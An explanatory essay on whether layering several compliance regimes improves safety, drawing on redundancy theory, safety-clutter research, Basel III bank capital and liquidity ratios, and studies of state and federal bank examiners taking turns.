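# Does layering several compliance regimes on one product improve safety?

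## How extra layers of checking could add safety or waste it

A compliance regime is a set of rules, with its own documents, checks and enforcer, that a product or firm must satisfy. Governments write most of them, but insurers, large customers and private certification bodies also run their own. Layering means that two or more regimes apply to the same product or firm. Scholars have disagreed about the value of this duplication for more than fifty years. Some see each extra regime as a backup, because one inspector may find a fault that another missed. Others suspect that the same few engineers fill in more forms and the product gets no safer.

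A manufacturer of software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, for example, must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation to sell it in the European Union. In a procedure called a conformity assessment, the manufacturer submits technical documentation describing the product, its risks and its tests to a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national government has authorised to check products before sale. Because the X-rays come from patients, the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also applies, and national data protection authorities enforce it. The EU AI Act will add requirements once its duties for high-risk AI systems take effect. If the firm also sells in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the software under American rules. Finally, many hospitals run a security review before they let a new supplier connect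 to their network. Each body that checks compliance is an assessor.

### Three kinds of layering

How much safety an extra regime can add depends on what its assessors look at.

Assessors under different regimes sometimes ask different questions. The notified body checks how many tumours the software misses, while the data protection authority checks whether the firm had a lawful basis for using the scans. Neither can answer the other's question by being more careful, so dropping either regime would leave a class of harm unchecked.

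Sometimes different assessors ask the same question, as when the notified body and the FDA both check whether the software is safe and works. If the FDA's reviewers redo the statistics or insist on results from American patients, they have a real chance of finding something the notified body overlooked.

Sometimes the firm submits the same evidence twice. Suppose its one validation study left out scans from older X-ray machines, and the software fails on those scans. Two assessors who read that study will both approve the software. Documents or test results that several assessors use are called shared evidence, and the firm usually produces them.

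A firm that collects two approvals may have passed two independent checks or had the same file read twice, and these cases look alike from outside. A check is independent if its chance of missing a defect does not depend on whether another check missed it.

Real industries mix the three kinds. Jean-Pierre Galland, in a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024), describes chemical and nuclear plants that already have their own safety regulator, where notified bodies also check pressure vessels, pipes and turbines under European product law. Galland leaves open whether this helps. Outside checks on critical components ought to make the whole plant safer, but the extra actors add complexity and can make it unclear who is responsible for what.

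### The arithmetic of extra checks

If three independent checks each catch 60% of a product's defects, the first misses 40%, the second misses 40% of those, and the third misses 40% of what remains. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the defects and catch 93.6%, although no single check catches more than 60%.

Now suppose that all three assessors read the same file, and that 30% of the defects leave no trace in it because the firm never tested the conditions that bring them out. If each assessor still catches 60% of the defects the file reveals, together they catch 0.7 × 0.936, or 65.5% of all defects. A fourth reader raises the total to 68.2%, and no number of readers can raise it above 70%. If the fourth assessor instead runs the software on fresh scans from a hospital's archive and independently catches 60% of all defects, including those missing from the file, the total rises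 to 86.2%.

*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper from NASA's technical archive, states that no amount of redundancy can push the chance of total failure below the chance of an event that disables every copy at once. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 39 seconds into its flight. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation and other complex systems, explains that the guidance software produced a number too large for the computer, which shut down and handed control to an identical backup. The backup received the same number and shut down a few milliseconds later. Downer also describes a Lockheed airliner that suffered a multiple engine failure because one maintenance team had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without their seals.

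The usual remedy is to make the copies different, for instance by having separate teams write the backup software. Experiments cited by Downer show that this works better than using identical copies, but not as well as full independence would predict. Teams with similar training tend to produce similar designs, and all teams struggle with the same unusual conditions. Assessors may have the same problem if they trained in the same profession and use the same technical standards, even if they work in different agencies and never share files.

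The calculation so far ignores the effort that checking takes, but the people who prepare for audits are often the people who would otherwise be testing the product. A simple model is that a check catches a share of defects equal to 1 − exp(−effort), so each extra unit of effort finds the same fraction of the defects still left. A 60% check takes about 0.92 units, so the three independent checks above used a total of about 2.75 units. The gain from 60% to 93.6% came entirely from tripling the effort.

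If the total effort instead stays at 1.5 units, splitting it among regimes catches no more defects. A single regime with all 1.5 units catches 77.7% of defects. Three regimes with 0.5 units each catch 39.3% apiece and 77.7% together.

Each regime also adds a fixed overhead, because staff must work out its requirements, convert their records to its format and host its auditors. If that overhead is 0.2 units per regime, one regime leaves 1.3 units for finding defects, enough to catch 72.7% of them. Three regimes leave 0.9 units, enough to catch 59.3%.

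| Number of checks or regimes | Independent checks | Checks on shared evidence that hides 30% of defects | Fixed effort of 1.5, overhead of 0.2 per regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 65.5% | 59.3% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 68.2% | 50.3% |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for a real industry. The formula also assumes that an hour of work finds as much whoever does it. If one assessor runs out of ideas after a week, a second assessor with a different background will find more in the second week, so splitting the work is better. In real cases, an extra regime still has to add more checking than it uses up, for example through a publicly paid inspector or a test that the firm would have skipped.

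*Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, points out that every regulation adds overhead, because even the smallest firm needs a minimum amount of time to find, interpret and apply it. The paper cites an estimate that regulation costs small businesses 30 to 36% more per employee than large ones. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where Adams worked, commissioned the paper for a debate about cutting the regulatory burden, and it covers the costs in far more detail than the benefits.

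### Landau's case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because so much of it is redundant.

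Landau complained that public administrators wanted organisations without any overlap, in which each unit fits the next precisely. Such an organisation works only if every unit works. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post that applies Landau to military procurement, gives the example of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, which will all succeed only 36.6% of the time. Landau took his remedy from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown in 1956 how to get reliable answers from unreliable computers by feeding the same data to several machines and accepting the majority's result. Costs rise in proportion to the number of machines, while the chance of failure shrinks geometrically.

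Landau also wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). By that reasoning, a manufacturer of the X-ray software with only one approval cannot tell whether its assessor was thorough. If a second assessor refuses the product, the manufacturer learns something about the software and regulators learn something about the assessor who passed it.

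Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, reports that most academics still think policymakers should reduce overlap between government programmes as far as possible. The legal scholars who defend overlap rely on the programmes being independent. Food stamps and a tax credit for low earners, for example, both relieve poverty, and one can fail without the other. In the United States, on Doran's account, congressional committees with overlapping territory each create and protect their own programmes, and so produce redundancy "by accident rather than by design". Layers that arise in this way may still catch errors, but nobody chose them for their independence, which Landau's arithmetic requires.

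The case for extra layers of checking also depends on each unit working as hard after a second one is added. Ting (2003) noted in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work took agencies' behaviour as given, and built a model in which agencies choose their own effort.

### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials moved quickly to put more guards around nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce in three ways. In a common-mode error, one failure defeats the other protections too, as when a new guard turns out to be working for the attackers. In social shirking, each guard relaxes because the others are watching. In overcompensation, managers feel safer and start to accept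 risks they would have refused before.

Each has a plausible counterpart in layered compliance. An assessor may check the clinical statistics less carefully because another agency has already cleared the product. A manufacturer with three certificates may test its updates less before releasing them.

Adding a safeguard can do direct harm, as Downer shows with an example about aircraft engines. In the example, an aircraft can fly on a single engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Downer notes that Boeing used the same reasoning with realistic probabilities to argue that its 777 is safer with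 two engines.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system and kept adding guards. Common-mode error made the system backfire, and social shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause any backfiring. The simulation shows that the argument that extra guards can reduce security is internally consistent, but not how often they do more harm than good at real plants. *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn's reply to Sagan, cites interviews with guards as some evidence that effects of this kind appeared at American nuclear plants after 2001. It concludes only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and leaves open whether more guards would bring a substantial benefit.

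### Safety clutter

In 2018, safety researchers coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make work safer. They traced it to duplication, excessive detail, and rules applied outside the settings they suit. It builds up because organisations can easily add rules, particularly after an accident, but rarely have occasion to remove them. Much of it is box-ticking, in which people complete the required document or step without doing the safety work behind it.

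Layered regimes are one source of extra safety paperwork. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. A union official described firms that must meet both Victoria's state safety laws and a federal commissioner's slightly different requirements. One contractor said, "In 20 days we had nine audits." Another dealt with four or five external auditors a year and kept rewriting the company's safety system because each wanted something different. The contractor with the nine audits also described the competition for staff time in the arithmetic above, saying that four safety staff were pulled off a site to deal with paperwork and that all influence over what people there were doing was lost.

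These are accounts from people who bear the cost of the audits, and Lim and colleagues say that nobody has tested what happens when a firm removes the supposed clutter. For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues spent about 200 hours observing work on 11 construction sites and held three long sessions with 29 experienced practitioners. They separate "pure" clutter, which has little value however well people carry it out, from "conditional" clutter, a useful activity that poor design or delivery has spoiled. A risk assessment too long for anyone to read is conditional clutter, and shortening it makes more sense than abolishing it. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries.

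### Fish farms and coastal ships in Norway

*How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020) examines how paperwork grows inside Norwegian firms. It draws on 2017 interviews with 35 people at seven salmon-farming companies and 10 navigators from six shipping companies. The state's rules in both industries are short. They require a company to have a safety management system that suits its operations and leave the details to the company.

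The fish farms still face several layers of checking. They keep one management system for worker safety and another for fish welfare, escapes and quality, and a different regulator supervises each. Private certifiers and insurers add their own audits, which the interviewees described as more frequent and more extensive than the government's.

Størkersen and colleagues found three reasons why short rules turned into thick binders:

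- Auditors want records, so firms turn practical work into tasks that leave a written trace.
- Managers fear blame after an accident and write procedures even for things that go without saying.
- Firms buy or design systems that auditors will recognise and approve.

One ship's crew threw away its simple sheets and received 23 binders. Another ship was marked down for not planning each voyage separately, although its voyages were all the same. The navigators explained that the usual way to close such a case is to add a procedure. Størkersen and colleagues call this readiness to go to great lengths just to be auditable "auditism". Størkersen's later chapter on it, in Le Coze and Journé's book, describes auditable tasks that run alongside the real work and take attention away from it.

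There is good evidence of how this happens but only weak evidence of how it affects safety. The team used only the interviewees' remarks about overregulation and left out their good experiences, and they acknowledge that this skews the material. They did not compare accident rates between companies with extensive documentation and companies with little.

Some of the quotations support layering. A manager at one fish farm said that one auditor might walk past a crane in terrible condition, while another, who had lived through a serious chemical accident as a factory manager, concentrated on chemicals. The manager found this annoying, but such differences are a sign of independence, and two auditors with different blind spots will together see more than either would alone. The manager of a fish-farm site said that private audits had first produced about a hundred points to fix and now produced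 almost none. The farm may have become safer, or its staff may have learned how to pass. A ship's officer who had thought everything was in order said that an auditor on an annual visit "saw everything we ourselves had become blind to".

### Why the effect on safety is hard to measure

In *Regulatory overlap*, Robb, Candy and Deane (2023) systematically reviewed academic work, across countries and disciplines, on regulatory failure caused by overlapping rules, and used quantitative measures of how the sources connect. The problems they describe are repeated inspections, repeated data collection and rules that contradict each other. They concluded that the literature offers no clear principles for reducing unnecessary overlap, and left open whether more research would produce such principles or whether the problem is too varied to have any. Because the review started from the premise that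 overlap is a problem, it did not test whether overlap also prevents harm.

Direct tests are scarce because the obvious measures of safety change when scrutiny does. People often treat a recall, which is the correction or removal of a product already in use, as a rough sign of a safety failure. Suppose that a class of medical devices contains 100 serious defects and that existing checks find 40 of them after sale, leading to 40 recalls. A new regime then makes manufacturers design more carefully, so only 80 defects arise, and closer scrutiny finds 48 of them after sale. Recalls rise from 40 to 48, suggesting a decline in safety, even though the number of undiscovered defects in use falls from 60 to 32. Inspection ratings have the same flaw, because an examiner who looks harder will usually find more to mark down.

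Comparisons between products are also hard to interpret, because regulators put the most rules on the products that can do the most damage. A pacemaker faces more regimes than a step counter and injures more people, and it would do so even if every regime worked perfectly.

Comparing accident counts before and after a new rule can make the rule look better or worse than it is. Hale and colleagues observe that serious accidents tend to produce new rules. A year with unusually many accidents is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the government does, which makes the new rules look more effective than they are. Størkersen and colleagues cite studies in which accidents went up after safety management rules came in. The paperwork may have distracted crews, crews who now had to keep records may have reported accidents they would once have kept quiet about, or traffic may have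 grown, and a before-and-after count cannot separate these explanations.

Research on the regulation of health professionals has had similar difficulties. Browne and colleagues (2021) cite a 2011 review that judged the evidence on how such regulation changes behaviour to be "both sparse and weak".

Better evidence needs either an outcome that assessors cannot change by looking harder, such as deaths or bankruptcies, or rules or assessors that vary for reasons unrelated to risk. Banking offers some of both, and Bank of England researchers could test combinations of requirements against a list of banks that had failed. Diagnostic software has no such list, because a tumour it missed may be discovered years later or never.

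## Several capital and liquidity rules for the same bank

Banks lend out money that mostly belongs to other people. When borrowers default, the losses fall first on the bank's capital, which is roughly what shareholders have invested plus the profits the bank has kept. A bank whose losses exceed its capital cannot repay everyone it owes. A bank can also fail while most of its loans are sound, if depositors and lenders want their money back sooner than it can raise the cash. Capital rules guard against the first kind of failure and liquidity rules against the second.

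The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, writes international standards that each country turns into its own rules. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, it produced Basel III, which requires large banks to meet several capital and liquidity ratios at once. The same supervisor usually enforces all of them, so they are layers within one compliance regime. Even so, researchers can use the list of failed banks to test what each layer adds.

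### Three ratios on one balance sheet

Suppose a bank owns £20 billion of government bonds, £50 billion of mortgages and £30 billion of business loans. It funds these assets with £5 billion of capital, £80 billion of deposits and £15 billion that it borrows overnight from other financial firms.

The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. This bank's ratio is 5/100, or 5%.

The risk-weighted capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its assets, with each asset weighted by its riskiness. If government bonds count at 0%, mortgages at 40% and business loans at 100%, the bank has 0 + 20 + 30 = £50 billion of risk-weighted assets. With £5 billion of capital, its ratio is 5/50, or 10%.

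The net stable funding ratio divides the funding that should still be there in a year by the amount the bank's assets require. Suppose all of the capital and 90% of the deposits count as stable, but none of the overnight borrowing does. That gives 5 + 72 = £77 billion. If the bank needs stable funding for 85% of its loans and 5% of its bonds, it needs 68 + 1 = £69 billion. The ratio is 77/69, or 112%.

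The percentages in this example are simpler than the real ones. Basel III's basic levels are 3% for the leverage ratio, 8.5% for the risk-weighted ratio (a 6% minimum plus a 2.5% buffer) and 100% for stable funding. The table shows what happens if the bank makes one change at a time.

| Change to the bank | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 10.0% | 112% |
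| Moves £20 billion from mortgages to business loans | 5.0% | 8.1% | 112% |
| Borrows £80 billion overnight to buy government bonds | 2.8% | 10.0% | 105% |
| Replaces £15 billion of deposits with overnight borrowing | 5.0% | 10.0% | 92% |

Each change pushes one ratio below its level and leaves the other two above theirs. The bond purchase nearly doubles the bank's size but doesn't change the risk-weighted ratio, because government bonds carry a risk weight of zero. Yet a 3% fall in the price of the bank's £100 billion of bonds would wipe out £3 billion of its £5 billion of capital. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after rising interest rates caused losses on its long-term securities.

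Before the crisis, most regulators relied on the risk-weighted ratio. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, had only five risk weights. The second, in 2004, let banks estimate risks with their own models and lowered capital requirements for those that did. Basel III kept the ratio in a stricter form and added the other ratios, partly because each targets a different weakness and partly because nobody knows how wrong the risk weights are.

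### A test on the banks of 2006

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues tested whether the extra ratios would have helped to pick out the banks that failed in the crisis. They used the 2006 ratios of 76 banks from around the world, each with more than $100 billion in assets. Their study, *The more the merrier?*, appeared as a Bank of England staff paper in 2021 and in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2023.

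Each of their single-ratio rules predicts that a bank will fail if one ratio is below a threshold, such as a leverage ratio below 3%. The combined rule predicts failure if any of the three ratios is below its own threshold. The hit rate is the share of failed banks that a rule flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of surviving banks it flags. For example, if 40 of 100 banks later failed, and a rule flagged 34 of them and 15 of the 60 survivors, its hit rate would be 85% and its false-alarm rate 25%.

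A high enough threshold catches every failure but also flags every healthy bank. For each hit rate from 5% to 95%, the team therefore searched for the thresholds that produced the fewest false alarms.

Buckmann and colleagues report on the Bank's staff blog that, at hit rates below 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three ratios together, and both did better than the risk-weighted or stable funding ratio alone. At higher hit rates, the combination performed best. They argue that regulators should care most about these higher rates, because the failure of a large bank harms society far more than unnecessary scrutiny of a sound one.

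The combination also reached a given hit rate with looser thresholds. To catch 85% of the failures, the best thresholds were:

| Ratio | Threshold when used alone | Threshold in the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

The thresholds can be looser because a weak bank that passes one test may fail another. Looser thresholds are an advantage if a very strict limit on any single ratio would be expensive. In the combination, the leverage threshold falls by about a sixth, while the risk-weighted threshold falls by almost two-fifths. This suggests that the leverage ratio still detects most weak banks and that the other two mainly catch extreme cases.

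### When a measure becomes a target

The risk-weighted ratio was the worst predictor of the three, although it was the one that regulators had enforced before the crisis. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain this. The law holds that a measure becomes less informative once people have to meet a target for it. A bank can keep its risk-weighted ratio healthy while becoming more fragile by borrowing heavily to buy assets with low weights, as the example bank did with its government bonds.

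North American regulators had already enforced a leverage ratio before the crisis. In a separate test of North American banks, the order reversed and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. This fits Goodhart's law, since a bank facing a leverage limit has an incentive to hold riskier assets that earn more, and only the risk-weighted ratio reflects the added risk. In both regions, a rule using the two ratios together predicted failure better than the best single ratio.

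The team notes that banks in the two regions may have run different risks. Haldane and Madouros, two Bank of England officials, had found a similar reversal among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed after 2007. They suggested that the existing leverage rule might explain it, or that risk weights might work better for small banks with simple loans, which are easier to assess. Both reversals come from North American banks, so neither isolates the effect of the rule from other features of banking there.

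If Goodhart's law is the right explanation, the case for layering is stronger, because a bank that games one ratio tends to worsen another. The same explanation complicates the study's forecast, because almost no bank was trying to meet a stable funding target in 2006, and the ratio may be less revealing now that banks manage it.

### The case against complexity

The best-known criticism of the growth of bank regulation is *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech given at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole. A dog catches a frisbee without solving the physics, using a rule of thumb: it runs so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators facing an unpredictable financial system should likewise use a few simple rules.

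Bank capital rules had become longer and more complex. The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616. A large, complex bank that once needed fewer than ten calculations to work out its capital ratio now needed several million. Many of those calculations relied on estimates from 20 to 30 years of data, which barely covers one cycle of boom and crisis. A model with that many estimated quantities can fit past data closely by treating chance events as patterns, and then predict badly.

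In a sample of about 100 large banks, 37 failed or needed government help. Those 37 had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different.

A second experiment is more directly relevant to layering. Haldane and Madouros predicted failures among small American banks using five indicators that supervisors commonly use, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They estimated the model on a random sample of 100 banks, tested it on 4,279 others, and repeated this 10,000 times. The five-indicator model predicted failures less accurately than any of the indicators alone, and even less accurately than giving every bank the same average chance of failing. With samples of 1,000 banks, it was more accurate than using the average but less accurate than a single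 liquidity indicator.

Complex rules also have drawbacks that a prediction test doesn't measure. Haldane and Madouros cited a McKinsey estimate that complying with Basel III would take up to 200 full-time jobs at a mid-sized European bank. They also thought box-ticking had contributed to the crisis, because supervisors who had to monitor many small risks may have overlooked those that could make a bank fail.

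The Buckmann study is only a partial answer to this. Its combined rule has three thresholds, whereas the five-indicator model required estimating a weight for each indicator, which is hard to do from 100 banks. Most of the complexity that Haldane and Madouros criticized was in the risk-weighted ratio, and they did not want to rely on one number. They proposed removing banks' own models from the rules and putting the leverage and risk-weighted ratios on "a more equal footing", so that banks could not exploit either alone. Sujit Kapadia worked on the Buckmann study, and Haldane and Madouros had used his early results.

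Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, a column in American Banker, complained that commentators had widely misunderstood Haldane's speech and that the *Wall Street Journal* had taken it as an argument against hiring more examiners. The speech did call for fewer supervisors, but for much more experienced ones with more freedom to use their judgement.

Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026) give a different answer in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*. They studied changes to bank rules in 21 countries, nearly all advanced economies, between 1995 and 2025. They used a language model to compare the changes in pairs and judge which was stricter and, separately, which was more complicated to comply with. They then tracked a market-based estimate of the risk banks posed to the whole financial system.

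This estimate fell by about 22% over the two years after changes that made the rules both stricter and more complex. Changes that made the rules stricter but not more complex also reduced it, but the effect faded within a year. Ellis and colleagues infer that banks find simple rules easier to get around. Changes that added complexity but little strictness did harm, as bank shares then lagged the wider market by about 16%.

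These results describe whole countries, and strictness and complexity are hard to separate because the two scores had a correlation of about 0.9 among the Basel III changes. Governments also tend to tighten rules while recovering from a crisis, when risk may be falling anyway. The team compared each country with an estimate of what would have happened without the change, but such an estimate can miss part of the recovery.

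### How far the banking result travels

The gain that Buckmann and colleagues found is partly a result of their method. Anyone choosing three thresholds can set two so low that they never flag a bank, which leaves the best single-ratio rule, so the combination cannot do worse than one ratio on the data used to choose the thresholds. Only a test on other data can show that it does better. The team ran such tests and found broadly the same results with 2005 data, but those ratios were for the same kind of bank before the same crisis. The next crisis may hurt banks in a different way, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

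The study also measures only how well the rules predict bank failure. Nobody forced the banks flagged in 2006 to raise more capital, so the results cannot show how many would have survived under such a requirement. The study also leaves out Basel III's other liquidity rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, because too few banks had published the data.

The ratios all rely on the bank's accounts, so in the detection arithmetic they count as checks that share evidence. If the example bank had overvalued its business loans by £2 billion, its true capital would be £3 billion, its true leverage ratio 3.1% and its true risk-weighted ratio 6.3%. Its published ratios would still be 5% and 10%, and the error would barely affect its stable funding ratio. Using three ratios helps when a bank reports honestly but takes risks that one formula misses. It helps much less when the accounts are wrong, and finding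 that out requires someone to examine the loan files.

A ratio also takes less work than an audit. Once a bank has its accounts in order, calculating another ratio takes little effort, and the supervisor can apply it to every bank on the same day. A second set of technical documentation for a medical device takes months of engineers' time. The study supports adding a few simple measurements that fail in different ways, but it does not directly support adding documents or audits.

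### Overlap between the ratios in 2025 and 2026

Regulators in the United States and Britain have since loosened some of the overlapping requirements while keeping both capital ratios.

The American change concerns the largest banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. They had to keep a leverage ratio of 5%, and their deposit-taking subsidiaries 6%. *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025), by Federal Reserve staff, explains the objection to these requirements. A leverage rule requires the same capital for every asset, so under a 5% rule $100 million of government bonds needs $5 million of capital, the same as $100 million of risky loans that earn far more. If the leverage rule is the one that limits a bank, the bank has an incentive to take more risk. The staff wanted the ratio to be a backstop that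 rarely limits banks.

The new rule, which took effect on 1 April 2026, replaces the fixed extra requirement with one that depends on each bank's importance to the financial system. For the subsidiaries, the total is capped at 4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). Aiken and colleagues estimated that the rule would lower requirements by $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the parent companies and by $219 billion for the subsidiaries. Almost all of the subsidiaries' existing capital would have to stay within the wider group.

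Critics said the proposal would make the banks and the financial system less safe. The staff accepted that banks might use the new room to borrow more against assets whose risk weights are too low, such as securities with a zero weight. They judged that the benefits justified this risk.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for banks' main form of capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets in December 2025. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that the leverage ratio guards against excessive borrowing and errors in how banks measure risk. The committee had expected the risk-weighted ratio to be the tighter limit for most banks most of the time. By late 2025 the leverage rules were tighter for three of the seven major banks, because average risk weights had fallen by 7.5 percentage points since 2016.

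Falling risk weights could mean that banks are making safer loans or that they have learned to make loans look safer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) found some evidence of safer lending but also growth in complex and opaque loans, for which a leverage ratio is especially useful. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee kept the ratio for that reason.

The committee did find a mistake in how the layers interacted. In 2019 it raised a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in normal times and can run down in a recession. Regulators lowered other risk-weighted requirements to compensate, but made no matching change to the leverage rules, which became stricter by accident. This most affected banks that lend mainly within Britain. The committee proposed removing the buffer from the leverage rules, cutting the minimum leverage ratio from 3.25% to 3%, and adding a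 small buffer that it could release in a crisis.

The last part of the review covered three risk-weighted requirements that serve different purposes but all depend on how much a bank lends at home. In October 2026 the Treasury asked the committee to address these overlaps (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026). A month later the committee supported cutting the average requirement for large domestic banks from 13.6% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports that recent stress tests had not shown that banks with concentrated domestic lending were more exposed to a downturn. Together with the leverage changes, the proposals would lower requirements across the major banks by about half a percentage point in normal times.

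Two capital requirements that respond to the same risk still leave the bank holding more capital, which can absorb a loss from any source. Removing the overlap could therefore reduce that protection, unlike removing a duplicate form. The Bank of England put its 13% benchmark towards the lower end of the range likely to be best for long-run growth. It warned against going much lower unless better measurement of risk made some of the existing requirements redundant.

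## State and federal examiners taking turns at the same bank

A bank that overvalues its loans can still meet every required ratio, so supervisors also send examiners to read the loan files. At many American banks, state and federal examiners take turns and use the same rating system. Economists have compared the two sets of ratings for the same banks, which shows what a second assessor can find when it asks the same question as the first.

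An American bank gets its charter, or licence, from either the federal government or a state. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Between 1996 and 2010, state-chartered banks made up about 80% of commercial banks and held 38% of the assets.

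State and federal examiners once visited many of these banks in the same year. To reduce this burden, the Riegle Act of 1994 let federal agencies accept a state examination in place of their own. State and federal examiners now alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. Under the Federal Reserve's 1995 *Guidelines for Relying on State Examinations*, a state's report should contain enough information for a federal reviewer to rate the bank independently. The federal agencies can consider the state's budget, staffing and training, and can send their own examiners if the report looks inadequate or the bank seems to be deteriorating seriously.

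Only banks in good condition take part. The Federal Reserve's *Examinations and Inspections—Of State Member Banks*, a 1994 letter, excludes banks with unsatisfactory ratings or more than $10 billion in assets. In the years the economists studied, the FDIC alternated exams with the states only at banks with less than $250 million in assets and examined larger ones jointly with the states.

### CAMELS ratings

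An examination ends with a CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank an overall rating on the same scale.

Regulators keep the ratings confidential, but a poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium, block a merger or a new branch, and limit the bank's access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve.

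Examiners can base a capital score largely on published figures, but a management score depends more on judgement. According to a May notice (Federal Register, 2026), regulators analysed the ratings given since 2000 and found that management had influenced the overall rating more than any other component.

### Why the rotation works as an experiment

Simply comparing the ratings of state and federal supervisors would be misleading, because banks can choose their supervisor. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to a different federal regulator in 2007 after its previous regulators had begun to question its property appraisals and some of its loans. If weak banks look for lenient supervisors, a difference in ratings may reflect differences between the banks rather than between the examiners.

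The rotation removes this problem because a bank's examiner is set by a schedule. Suppose the state examines a bank in 2001, the FDIC in 2002 and the state again in 2003. The bank's condition may change from year to year, but there is no reason for it to be consistently worse in the FDIC's years. Across thousands of banks on different schedules, a consistent difference between state and FDIC ratings must come from the examiners.

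*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) uses this arrangement to study about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. It compares each bank's ratings under one supervisor with its ratings under the other, after removing changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. Banks that started with a federal turn in 1996 had almost the same average rating as those that started with a state turn.

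### Tougher ratings from federal examiners

Federal examiners' overall ratings were 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners', equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a full grade worse. The gap is large for a rating that seldom changes, at about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's ratings over time. It was widest for management, at 0.119 points, and narrowest for liquidity, at 0.057.

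| Rating changes | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades at banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at banks shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners are almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The shares in the table give a ratio of 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners gave more of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal exam and partly recovered after a state one.

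Banks' own reports also changed during federal turns. The average share of loans at least 90 days overdue or no longer counted as earning interest rose by 0.04 percentage points, from about 1.2%. Capital rose by 0.07 percentage points, from about 16% of risk-weighted assets, and profits fell slightly. These effects are small, but each turn lasted only 12 to 18 months.

A change of examiner is unlikely to make borrowers stop paying, so federal examiners probably made banks report bad loans they already had. The worse figures would then be a sign of closer checking, as a rise in recalls can be. In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) found more direct evidence that strict regulators were more likely to make banks correct and refile their financial reports, especially before economic downturns and at banks with riskier assets. Chicago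 Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* explains that the team concentrated on errors that had inflated banks' capital. A corrected report is better evidence than a low rating because it identifies a particular mistake.

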